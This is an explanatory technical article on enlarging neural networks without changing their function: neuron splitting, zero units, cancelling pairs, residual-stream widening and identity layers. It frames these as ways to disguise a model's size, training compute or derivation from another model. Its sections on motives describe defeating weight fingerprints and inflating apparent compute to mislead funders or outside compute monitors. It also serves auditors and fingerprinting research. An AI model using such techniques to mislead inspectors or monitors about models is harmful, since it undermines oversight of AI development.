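# Enlarging a neural network without changing its function, as a way to disguise its size and origin

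## What a network's weights reveal, and why expansion is not a symmetry

A function-preserving expansion adds units or layers to a trained neural network without changing its output for any input. The original model is the network before the change, and the expanded model is the network after it. Machine-learning researchers devised such expansions in the 2010s to save training time. An expansion also enlarges the file of weights and changes the shapes of its matrices, although the network has learned nothing new. This matters to an inspector, meaning anyone who examines finished weights to work out how large a network the developers trained, how much computing the training took, or whether the model is derived from someone else's.

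### Units, weights and rank

The basic element of a neural network, the unit or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. Here is a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one output:

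h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
y = 2h₁ − 6h₂

For the input (1, 1) the hidden units give 7 and 1, and the output is 8. For (2, −1) they give 2 and 0, and the output is 4. The first unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2. Stacking the incoming weights of a layer row by row gives its weight matrix, here two rows by two columns. Training is the slow adjustment of all these weights until the outputs fit the data. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum. It behaves like one more incoming weight, and the examples leave it out.)

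A matrix stretches space, and its singular values are the stretch factors along perpendicular directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The rank is the number of independent directions in the matrix, which equals the number of singular values above zero. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because its second row is twice the first, and its singular values are 5 and 0. In real weights, singular values are rarely exactly zero. If the 0 in this example were 0.001, the exact rank would be 2. The numerical rank counts only singular values above a chosen threshold, so at a threshold of 0.01 it would still be 1.

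Most language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its blocks read that vector, compute something and add the result back in. If the vector is (3, 1) and a block computes (0, 2), the next block receives (3, 3). This running vector is called the residual stream, and its length is the model's hidden width. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which is similar to the small network above but larger.

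### Size, compute and origin

Parameter count is the easiest property to infer, because the file records the shape of every matrix. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual approximation, N ≈ 12 × layers × width². In each layer, the attention block has four width-by-width matrices, which contribute 4 × width². A standard feed-forward block has two matrices, connecting the stream to a hidden layer four times as wide and back, which contribute 8 × width². The formula leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the formula gives 6.4 billion parameters. Its layers actually have three feed-forward matrices and 11,008 hidden units, and counting from those shapes gives 6.5 billion.

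Compute takes one step more. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open code-generation model, derives the cost per weight: on the forward pass each weight needs a multiplication and an addition for every token, and the backward pass costs about twice that, since it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Six operations per weight per token, over D training tokens, makes

C ≈ 6ND.

For Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters (N) and 2 trillion training tokens (D), the formula gives about 8.4 × 10²² operations. It leaves out the work attention does in comparing tokens with each other, and the fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12 to 20 per cent higher for three Llama 2 models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, calculates compute without N, from layer count, width, feed-forward width, vocabulary size, sequence length and the number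 of training tokens. The inspector can get the architectural quantities from the weight file, but she has to take D from the developer's own account or from an assumption about normal practice. Of the formula's two variables, she can therefore check only N.

The third inference, origin, requires a second model for comparison. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) asks whether model A was derived from model B by continued training, fine-tuning or some other modification, or was trained from scratch. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so a close match between the units of two separately trained models would be an unlikely coincidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models had independent random starts. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test identified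 all 69 related pairs, even when one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

Comparing weights with the wrong statistic can make unrelated models look related. At the start of 2026, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Upstage's Solar-Open-100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar in a state programme for models built from scratch. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), his evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, the scale factors in a normalising step between blocks. He expected about 0.38 for unrelated models. But these weights start near 1 and stay near 1 in almost any model, so their cosine similarity is high even when the models are unrelated. For example, the lists (1.1, 0.9, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.1, 0.9) have a cosine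 similarity of 0.995, although they differ from 1 in entirely different positions. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, was close to zero for Solar and GLM. Upstage opened its training records at a public session, and Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported the end of the affair.

### Three changes that keep the function and the shapes

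Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. An exact symmetry is a change of weights that keeps both the function and all the dimensions. Let the two inputs of the small network stand for a residual stream of length two. Then the same function has all of these versions, and the last row looks ahead to expansion:

| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Length of incoming × size of outgoing |
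|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4), (0, 1) | 2, −6 | 10, 6 |
| Units reordered | (0, 1), (3, 4) | −6, 2 | 6, 10 |
| First unit rescaled | (30, 40), (0, 1) | 0.2, −6 | 10, 6 |
| Stream rotated | (−4, 3), (−1, 0) | 2, −6 | 10, 6 |
| First unit split (expansion) | (3, 4), (3, 4), (0, 1) | 1, 1, −6 | 5, 5, 6 |

Reordering a layer's units does not change the network's function because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Rescaling also preserves the function because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancel out. The scale factor must be positive. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d free scale factors for a layer of d such units. Many current language models use gated feed-forward blocks instead of plain ReLU ones. Their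 hidden value is a product of two parts, one of them linear, and the linear part can be rescaled in the same way.

Rotation acts on the stream. For example, a quarter turn replaces (x₁, x₂) with (−x₂, x₁). If the incoming weights are turned the same way, the first unit computes −4·(−x₂) + 3·x₁, which is 3x₁ + 4x₂ as before. Everything that writes into the stream, from the token table onward, has to write rotated vectors, and everything that reads from it has to undo the rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that this works for a whole transformer, with any rotation, when the normalising step between blocks is RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, up to a constant, and rotation does not change length.

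The argument fails for LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's average before dividing. For example, if the stream is (3, 1), subtracting the average gives (1, −1), and a quarter turn then gives (1, 1). Turning first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the average then gives (−2, 2), which points in a different direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failure to the one direction that averaging singles out, the vector of all ones. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the scale factors into those that read from it. This produces an RMSNorm model with the same output, whose stream can be rotated freely.

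These symmetries make it harder to compare models by their weights entry by entry. The simpler tests of Zhu and colleagues lose their power if someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its hidden units. The solution is to use a statistic that the symmetries leave unchanged. Rescaling and rotation preserve the products 10 and 6 in the table's last column, and reordering changes at most their order, so they can be used to compare two models even when the raw weights look unrelated. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested the idea at scale by shuffling the feed-forward units in fine-tuned versions of four public models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Cosine similarity between the raw weights lost about 95 per cent of its signal, while a score built on products of matrices within each block changed by less than one part in ten million.

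Singular values can also serve as a fingerprint, since neither reordering nor rotation changes them, though rescaling does. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues, and reports that it barely changed after a permutation of the query and key matrices in the attention blocks.

### What changes when the network grows

The last row of the table splits the first unit into two copies, each with half the original outgoing weight. Both copies output the same value as the original unit, so their contributions to y add up to the original contribution and y is unchanged. But the network now has nine weights instead of six.

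Definitions of parameter symmetry exclude expansion. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a map from the parameter space of a fixed architecture to itself that preserves the network's function for every setting of the weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also requires the map to be a bijection, and therefore reversible. Expansion fits neither definition because it maps one parameter space into a larger one, here from six dimensions to nine. Reordering, rescaling and rotating the expanded network still leaves it with three hidden units.

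The algebra of Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, makes the difference easy to see. They describe a change to a layer's units by a matrix M, with h(before) = M·h(after), and multiply the next layer's weights by M to compensate. For a reordering or a rescaling M is square and has an inverse. For the split above, M has two rows and three columns:

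M = [ ½ ½ 0 ; 0 0 1 ]

Multiplying the old outgoing weights (2, −6) by M gives (1, 1, −6), as in the table. A matrix of this shape has no inverse. To get back to two units, the inspector must notice that the first two of the three units are copies and merge them, which works only because of this network's particular weights.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond reordering and positive rescaling, provided no two units switch on and off along the same boundary. Copies of a unit share a boundary, so the expanded network does not meet this condition, and it has a freedom the original lacked. The copies' outgoing weights could be 5 and −3 instead of 1 and 1, because only their sum affects the output. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) classes such equivalences as accidental symmetries because they depend on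 the parameter values and do not follow from the architecture.

A statistic that is invariant to every exact symmetry may still change when the network is expanded. In the example, the products 10 and 6 have become 5, 5 and 6, and the singular values of the incoming matrix have gone from about 5.06 and 0.59 to 7.12 and 0.60. Plain cosine similarity can't be computed, because one list of weights has six entries and the other has nine. Some quantities stay the same. Multiplying the outgoing weights by the incoming matrix gives (6, 2) for both networks, because the extra unit is inside the hidden layer. A wider residual stream would change the shape of even this product, so an inspector has to check invariance for each kind of expansion.

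### Who would want a larger network that does the same thing

One motive for enlarging a network is to hide that it derives from another. A developer who falsely claims independent work has reason to fear a comparison of the weights, and many comparisons assume equal dimensions. *FNF* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting language models, calls the reuse of copied weights in a changed structure "weight repackaging" and says that it makes most existing fingerprints inapplicable. Its example is SOLAR-10.7B, which was built from the weights of Mistral-7B and has 48 layers instead of 32. SOLAR illustrates the structural problem but is not evidence of concealment, because Upstage published the derivation. The added layers also changed the function, so the model needed more training.

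The other motive, deduced from C ≈ 6ND, is to make a small training run look large. An inspector who reads N off the matrix shapes will count added units as if they had been present throughout training, and so overestimate C. A company could use this to appear capable of bigger runs than it has managed, or to meet a funder's size requirement. If outside monitors compare a developer's chip use with the models it shows them, the developer could also use an inflated model to hide computing that went into something undeclared. Expansion cannot make a large run look small.

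The constructions were developed to save training time. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, wanted to avoid training every new design from scratch when a single run could take a month. They copied a trained network into a wider or deeper one that computed the same function, then trained the larger network further. Later researchers extended the method to other architectures and, as Painter (2024) recounts in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, used it to search through many candidate designs with less compute. Traces of expansion in a model's weights therefore don't prove deceit, because a developer may have grown the model just to save money.

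## Adding width without changing the function

A unit affects the next layer only through its outgoing weights, and the next layer adds up the contributions of all its inputs. Extra units are therefore harmless as long as the total stays the same. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(−x)

The first unit has incoming weight 2, a constant of 1 and outgoing weight 3. The second has incoming weight −1, no constant and outgoing weight −1. At x = 1 the units output 3 and 0, so f(1) = 9. At x = −2 they output 0 and 2, so f(−2) = −2.

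### Neuron splitting

Net2WiderNet, the widening procedure of Chen and colleagues, starts from a copy map g. To grow a layer from n units to q, the map assigns one of the original units to each position in the new layer. The first n positions keep their own units, so g(j) = j, and each later position gets a random choice from the n originals. Position j takes over all the incoming weights of unit g(j). Its outgoing weights are those of unit g(j), divided by the number of copies that unit now has:

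new outgoing weight of j = old outgoing weight of g(j) / |{i : g(i) = g(j)}|

Suppose the example layer grows from two units to five, with g = (1, 2, 1, 1, 2). The first unit has three copies, each with outgoing weight 3/3 = 1, and the second has two copies, each with outgoing weight −1/2. At x = 1, the three copies contribute 3 each, for a total of 9. At x = −2, the two copies contribute −1 each, for a total of −2.

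If two neighbouring layers are both widened, the matrix between them must repeat rows and columns according to both layers' maps, but it needs the division only on its input side. Any other values stored for each unit must follow the map for that unit's layer. For example, the image networks of Chen and colleagues use batch normalisation, which multiplies each unit's output by a learned factor. Each copy must take its factor and its incoming weights from the same unit, or it would compute something that neither original computes.

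Equal division is only one option. If k copies all output h and have outgoing weights v₁ to v_k, together they contribute (v₁ + … + v_k)·h. The function stays the same whenever

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k = v,

where v is the original outgoing weight. The first unit's 3 can become 5 and −2, for instance. If the next layer has several units, each copy has a list of outgoing weights, and the lists must add up entry by entry. A unit with outgoing weights (3, 1) could become two copies with (2, 0) and (1, 1).

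Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *LEMON*, split the original weight between the copies in unequal shares α and β, where α + β = 1. With equal shares, the copies would receive identical updates in later training and stay identical. Chen and colleagues avoided this by adding a little noise to the copies, but their wider network computes only approximately the same function.

With ReLU, the copies' incoming weights and biases can also differ by a positive scale factor. Since ReLU(4x + 2) = 2·ReLU(2x + 1), doubling a copy's incoming weight and bias while changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 leaves its contribution the same. Units whose incoming weights and biases match up to a positive scale factor are called twin units. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that does not scale this way, so splitting a GELU unit requires exact copies.

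Dividing a neuron's incoming weights among several neurons does not generally preserve the function, because the activation function is not linear. For the input (2, −1), ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) gives 2, but ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂) gives 6. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) divide the weights this way in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* to study whether features interfere less when they have more neurons to themselves. Their procedure therefore generally changes the function, and they train the network further afterwards.

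### Zero units and cancelling groups

A zero unit is one whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. If the outgoing weights are zero, the unit can compute anything, since the next layer multiplies the result by 0. If the incoming weights and the constant are zero, the unit outputs whatever its activation function gives for 0. That is 0 for ReLU and GELU but ½ for the logistic sigmoid, so a sigmoid unit needs zero outgoing weights. Painter traces this way of widening to Network Morphism, a 2016 method that requires the product of the added outgoing and incoming weights to be zero and ensures this by setting one of the two to zero.

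Painter's own method avoids the zeros. It adds units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. If the layer had incoming matrix W₁ and outgoing matrix W₂, the wider layer has

incoming: W₁, U, U (stacked)
outgoing: W₂, V, −V (side by side)

The two sets of new units produce the same outputs h, so their contributions, V·h and −V·h, sum to zero for any U and V. Each matching pair of units is the smallest kind of cancelling group. A group of three could have outgoing weights 4, 5 and −9, which also sum to zero.

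A cancelling group is the result of splitting a unit whose outgoing weight is 0, so the copies' outgoing weights must add up to 0. The same sum rule therefore covers all the added units with non-zero outgoing weights. Splitting a trained unit repeats its incoming weights, whereas the incoming weights of a cancelling pair can point in any direction. Painter wanted that freedom so that the new units could learn their own features, and reports a more diverse set of image filters after training than with Net2Net or Network Morphism.

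All three constructions can go into the example at once:

| Hidden unit | Outgoing weight | Output at x = 1 | Contribution | Output at x = −2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x + 1) | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(2x + 1), copy | −2 | 3 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(−x) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| ReLU(4x + 9), zero unit | 0 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x + 3), cancelling pair | 7 | 4 | 28 | 1 | 7 |
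| ReLU(x + 3), cancelling pair | −7 | 4 | −28 | 1 | −7 |
| Total | | | 9 | | −2 |

The layer now has three times as many units, and the outputs are still 9 and −2. On real hardware, the outputs may differ slightly from the original network's because computers round intermediate results, and a sum of six terms can round differently from a sum of two. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim equivalence only up to numerical tolerance.

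### One matrix for all three

In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, h(before) = M·h(after), and the next layer's weights change from W to WM. For the six-unit layer in the table, one suitable matrix is

M = [ 5/3 −2/3 0 0 7/3 −7/3 ; 0 0 1 0 0 0 ]

The first row of M recovers the first original unit, because the shares of its two copies, 5/3 and −2/3, sum to 1 and the remaining pair cancels. The second row selects ReLU(−x). With W = (3, −1), the product WM is (5, −2, −1, 0, 7, −7), which matches the table's column of outgoing weights.

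In M, the entries for the copies of a unit sum to 1 in that unit's row. A zero unit with no outgoing weights has a column of zeros, and the columns of a cancelling group sum to zero. M can also represent reordering and rescaling, so a single matrix can describe both an expansion and any shuffling that follows it.

The form WM does not quite reach every possible expansion. Take a layer with a single unit whose outgoing weights are (3, 1). For two copies, M has one row, and WM can produce only multiples of (3, 1). It therefore misses the valid split into (2, 0) and (1, 1). A more general rule is

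W(after) = WM + N, where N·h(after) = 0 for every input.

Here M = (½, ½) gives each copy (1.5, 0.5). N then adds (0.5, −0.5) to one copy and subtracts it from the other. Because the copies have equal outputs, N has no effect on the result. An inspector who expects copies to have proportional outgoing weights would miss such splits, although the copies' weights still add up to the original list.

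In a network with branches, every layer that reads the widened one needs the same M. According to Jiang and colleagues, two branches that are added together must have the same arrangement of units, so widening one means widening the other to match. For branches placed side by side, M consists of separate blocks, one for each branch. M can pass through an activation function, since equal inputs give equal outputs. Layer normalisation and attention combine different coordinates nonlinearly, and Jiang and colleagues treat them as barriers to M. Transformers contain both, so they need their own rules.

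### Hidden units and attention heads

The feed-forward block is the easy part of a transformer to widen. Only an activation function separates its two matrices, so splitting, zero units and cancelling groups all work as before. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, use zero units, giving the new hidden units arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They note that a developer can widen some layers this way and leave the others unchanged.

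In a gated feed-forward block, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, a gate row and an up-projection row. The unit passes the gate row's result through the activation function and multiplies it by the up-projection row's result. The down-projection then carries the product back to the residual stream. Splitting a unit therefore requires copying both rows. Suppose the gate gives 2 after activation, the up-projection gives 5 and the outgoing weight is 1, so the unit contributes 10. Two exact copies with outgoing weight ½ contribute 5 each. If the second copy had the right gate row but an up-projection row that gave 1, it would contribute only 1, and the total would be 6. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, likewise widen the gate and up-projections together and pair both with the down-projection. A zero unit needs zeros in only one place, which can be the up-projection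 row, the outgoing weights or, if the activation function gives 0 for 0, the gate row.

The sum rule also applies to whole attention heads, which behave like large units. For each token, a head computes three vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores, turns the scores into percentages and uses those to average the values. Each head then multiplies its result by its own slice of an output matrix, and the products add up in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues copy a head's query, key and value matrices and give the copies unequal shares of the output slice. Gesmundo and Maile add heads with arbitrary query, key and value weights and a slice of zeros. Two new heads with identical query, key and value weights and opposite output slices also cancel each other. In many recent models, several query heads share one set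 of keys and values, so a copied query head must use the same keys and values as the original.

Making each head larger takes more care. Longer value vectors cause no difficulty, because the output matrix reads them linearly. Longer queries and keys change the scores, which are

score = (query · key) / √d_k,

where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose d_k is 4 and the product of query and key is 8, so the score is 8/2 = 4. Gesmundo and Maile lengthen the vectors by adding zeros to the keys. At length 16 the product is still 8, but the divisor is now 4 and the score falls to 2. They correct this by multiplying the key weights by √(new length / old length), here 2. Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, repeat the vectors instead. With four copies the product becomes 32 and the score rises to 8, so they multiply the query weights by √(old length / new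 length), here ½. The two methods need opposite corrections.

Leaving the correction out would noticeably change how the head distributes its attention. When two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the head gives the first about 98 per cent of its attention. If the scores shrink to 2 and 0, the first token gets only 88 per cent.

Longer heads also interfere with position encodings. Many models use rotary encodings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The standard formula gives each pair its own rotation speed, so two copies of a pair would rotate at different speeds and no longer match. Samragh and colleagues fix this in the model's code by repeating the small model's position encoding as many times as the vector is repeated. Adding whole heads avoids both this problem and the √d_k correction. In their three main expansions, they doubled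 the number of heads and kept the length of each head's vectors the same.

### Widening the residual stream

Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream, so widening it requires changing nearly every matrix in the model, not just one incoming and one outgoing matrix.

Samragh and colleagues call their method HyperCloning. It repeats the whole stream, so x becomes (x, x), and the rule for each matrix depends on which of its sides has grown. The token table only writes to the stream, so it simply produces each vector twice. The final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, only reads from it. It repeats its weights at half size, since it now receives everything twice. A matrix with two larger sides becomes four half-size blocks:

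W → [ W/2 W/2 ; W/2 W/2 ]

If W is the single number 6 and the input is 5, the output is 30. The enlarged version has four entries, each equal to 3, and turns (5, 5) into (30, 30). Some models use the same table to read tokens in and to make predictions, so the halving has to happen elsewhere, for instance in the scale factors of the last normalising step.

Unequal blocks also work. The matrix with rows (6, 0) and (0, 6) and the matrix with rows (5, 1) and (2, 4) both turn (5, 5) into (30, 30). Samragh and colleagues get versions like the second one by adding random numbers to one block and subtracting them from its neighbour. Unlike the noise in Net2WiderNet, this noise (the matrix N in the general rule) leaves the function exactly unchanged, because both blocks receive the same input. The weights no longer look like copies, but the two entries in each row still add up to 6.

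Gesmundo and Maile instead pad the stream with zeros. Everything that writes to the stream gets zero weights for the new coordinates. Anything that reads from the stream can have any weights for those coordinates, because the coordinates are always zero. In terms of M, padding is [ I 0 ] and doubling is [ I/2 I/2 ], where I is the identity matrix.

Before a block reads the stream, though, a normalising step rescales it, and M has to get past that step. RMSNorm computes

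output_i = g_i · x_i / √(mean of the squares + ε),

where g_i is a learned gain for each coordinate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows the square root for two streams of length two, ignoring ε:

| Change to the stream | Divisor for (3, 1) | Divisor for (1, 3) | Correction to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 2.24 | none |
| Both coordinates copied once | 2.24 | 2.24 | none |
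| Only the first coordinate copied | 2.52 | 1.91 | no fixed value works |
| Six zeros added | 1.12 | 1.12 | × ½ |

Copying every coordinate the same number of times preserves the normalised values exactly, because the mean of the squares doesn't change. The gains must be repeated to match, but ε can stay the same. Copying coordinates unequally introduces an error that depends on the input. If only the first coordinate is duplicated, the normalised values are 11 per cent too small for (3, 1) and 17 per cent too large for (1, 3), and a fixed gain can't correct both.

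The added zeros lower the mean of the squares without changing their sum. When the width grows from d to D, the mean is multiplied by d/D, and the normalised values become too large by a factor of √(D/d). Gesmundo and Maile therefore multiply the gains by √(d/D). In the table, the width goes from 2 to 8, so the gains are multiplied by √(2/8) = ½.

Their formula leaves out ε, and the correction with ε follows from a line of algebra. Let S be the sum of the squares and ε′ the new constant. The padded model divides by √(S/D + ε′) and multiplies by √(d/D), which amounts to dividing by

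√(S/d + ε′·D/d).

The original divided by √(S/d + ε), so the two agree for every input only if ε′ = ε·d/D. A model that grows from width 4,096 to 5,120 needs its gains multiplied by about 0.894, and an ε of 0.00001 becomes 0.000008. If the developer leaves ε unchanged, the error is tiny when the stream's values are of ordinary size. But if their mean square is only 0.0001, doubling the width makes the normalised values about 4 per cent too small.

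Under RMSNorm, where the stream can be rotated freely, copying is nearly equivalent to padding. One fixed rotation turns every doubled vector into a padded one, for example (3, 1, 3, 1) into (3√2, √2, 0, 0), so a doubled stream is a padded stream scaled up by √2 and rotated. In both cases the wider stream varies in only d independent directions, even though the matrices are sized for D.

Samragh and colleagues show that equal copying is also exact under LayerNorm, because (3, 1, 3, 1) has the same average and spread as (3, 1). Padding with zeros is not exact, because it changes the average. For example, adding a zero to (3, 1) lowers the average from 2 to 4/3.

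This matters when the new width is not a multiple of the old one. Going from 512 to 768, for example, would copy some coordinates but not others. *bert2BERT* (2021), which adapted Net2WiderNet to transformers, repeats and rescales weights according to copy maps for each matrix's inputs and outputs. It reports that a gap at this point keeps the enlarged model from strictly preserving the function, but that the gap is too small to matter for training. Wang and colleagues classify the method as lossless when the new width is a multiple of the old one and as lossy otherwise.

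Their own solution pads the stream with its average. For example, (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 2), whose average is still 2. Subtracting the average gives (1, −1, 0), so the new coordinate becomes zero. The mean square after subtraction falls from 1 to 2/3, which they correct with the same factor as before, √(d/D), here √(2/3). The same change to ε makes the result exact. To put the average into the stream, they give each matrix that writes to the stream an extra row equal to the average of its existing rows. The blocks' contributions add up, and so do their averages, so the new coordinate stays equal to the average throughout the model.

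### Exact rules and approximate ones

With these rules, a developer can enlarge a transformer without any training. Samragh and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, then doubled its width from 1,024 to 2,048 and kept its 24 layers. This gave it the dimensions of OPT-1.3B, which has nearly four times as many parameters. They then trained this and two other enlarged models. Each matched the final accuracy of a randomly initialised model of the same size, and reached it 2.2 to 4 times faster.

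Preserving the function exactly may not be what made training faster. Yu and colleagues designed their rule to keep the typical size of the values flowing through the network, and it preserves the function only in some cases. If every hidden unit gets one copy, the rule halves the outgoing weights, as equal splitting does. If the developer instead doubles the layer by adding zero-initialised units, the rule shrinks the existing outgoing weights to 71 per cent of their size, which changes the output. In their experiments on a 2.5-billion-parameter language model enlarged halfway through training, models with this rescaling ended with a lower loss than models without it.

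Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, drop function preservation altogether. They shrink the inherited weights to 40 per cent of their original values, pad the matrices with zeros and add noise everywhere. Language models of up to 610 million parameters consistently trained better this way than with Net2Net. They also note that developers of large models have rarely adopted model growth of any kind, and partly attribute this to researchers' insistence on preserving the small model's performance.

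A developer who plans a long training run after the expansion therefore doesn't need exact rules, although some researchers use them anyway. Exact rules matter more to someone who wants to release the enlarged model without further training, because the errors of an approximate expansion would remain.

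## Adding depth without changing the function

An added unit contributes one more term to a sum, so the network's function stays the same if that term is zero. An added layer must instead be an identity layer, which passes on its input unchanged, because everything the next layer receives comes through it. How hard it is to build an identity layer depends on the activation function and on whether the network has a residual stream.

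### The idempotence condition

Net2DeeperNet, the deepening procedure of Chen and colleagues, inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the original layer computes φ(Wx), where φ is the activation function, the two layers that replace it compute

φ(I·φ(Wx)) = φ(φ(Wx)).

The identity matrix has no effect, but the activation function now acts twice. The function therefore stays the same only if

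φ(φ(z)) = φ(z)

for every z. Mathematicians call such a function idempotent. ReLU is idempotent because its outputs are never negative, and it leaves non-negative numbers alone. Chen and colleagues point out that the logistic sigmoid fails the condition, and Painter adds that tanh fails it too. So does GELU:

| Activation | φ(2) | φ(φ(2)) | φ(−1) | φ(φ(−1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
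| Sigmoid | 0.881 | 0.707 | 0.269 | 0.567 |
| tanh | 0.964 | 0.746 | −0.762 | −0.642 |
| GELU | 1.954 | 1.905 | −0.159 | −0.069 |

The errors carry through to the output. In the small network from before, 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(−x), the hidden units give 3 and 0 at x = 1. An inserted identity layer gives 3 and 0 again, so the output is still 9. If the network used the sigmoid instead of ReLU throughout, it would output 2.59 before the insertion and 1.60 after it.

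The idempotence condition applies to an inserted layer with the same number of units as the one below. With twice as many units, a GELU layer can also pass its input through exactly, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z for every z. One unit receives z, another receives −z, and the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. For z = 2, the outputs are 1.954 and −0.046, which differ by 2. An inspector therefore can't rule out an inserted layer just because the activation function is not idempotent. This method fails for the sigmoid and tanh, which flatten large values.

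Some image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of data. The new layer's learned scale and offset must be set to undo that rescaling, so Chen and colleagues first run training data through the network to measure the averages and spreads. Painter notes that the result is an identity only for one particular batch. He also describes how Network Morphism avoids the idempotence condition by giving the inserted layer an activation function that initially returns its input unchanged. A parameter turns this function into the usual one during training.

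### Residual blocks that add nothing

Identity layers are much easier to build in networks with a residual stream. A block in such a network computes x + F(x), so it passes x on unchanged whenever F(x) is zero. The simplest way to ensure this is to set the block's last matrix, its output projection, to zero. If the stream is (3, 1) and the block's hidden units give 7 and 250, a zero output projection turns those hidden values into (0, 0), and the next block receives (3, 1). The activation function doesn't need to be idempotent, and the block's other weights can have any values while still counting as parameters.

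The output projection doesn't have to be zero either. Painter's deepening method builds the end of the new block from cancelling pairs, so that F(x) is zero even though none of the matrices is zero. The method requires any activation function after the last projection to map 0 to 0, which transformers satisfy because they have no activation function there.

A transformer layer contains two residual blocks, one after the other. In the Llama models they compute

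x′ = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))
y = x′ + FFN(RMSNorm(x′)),

where FFN is the feed-forward block. The layer is an identity if both blocks add zero, so the developer has to zero both the attention block's output matrix and the feed-forward block's down-projection. Zeroing only the first leaves the feed-forward block free to change the stream, for example from (3, 1) to (4, −1). If the projections have constants as well as weights, the constants must also be zero. The Llama models have none.

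Unlike a wider residual stream, an identity layer requires no corrections to the gains or to ε, because it leaves the stream unchanged. With zero projections, it also introduces no rounding error, because adding an exact zero doesn't change a number.

*LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes the best-documented use of this construction. Its developers, from the University of Hong Kong, Tencent and two other institutions, wanted to teach Llama 2 7B more programming and mathematics without making it forget what it knew. They divided its 32 layers into eight groups of four and, after each group, inserted a copy of the group's last layer with the copy's two output projections set to zero. The resulting model had 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters, and initially gave the same outputs as Llama 2 7B.

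LLaMA Pro rejects an earlier method, by Shen and colleagues, that zeroes the scale factors of the normalising steps instead of the output projections. This also produces an identity layer, but its feed-forward block can't learn to do anything else. When the scale factors are zero, the gate and the up-projection both give 0, and each hidden value is the product of the two. Raising a scale factor from 0 to 0.01 might make the gate's output 0.005 and the up-projection's 0.01, so their product would be only 0.00005. The slope of the hidden value at zero is exactly zero, and because training follows the slope, it never changes the scale factors. Zero output projections avoid the problem because the hidden values that feed them are not zero. The problem doesn't matter to a developer who plans no further training, so an inspector should check the scale factors as well as the projections.

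LLaMA Pro then froze the original 32 layers and trained only the eight new ones, on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming test, the score rose from 13.1 for Llama 2 to 28.7. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it rose from 46.9 to 47.9.

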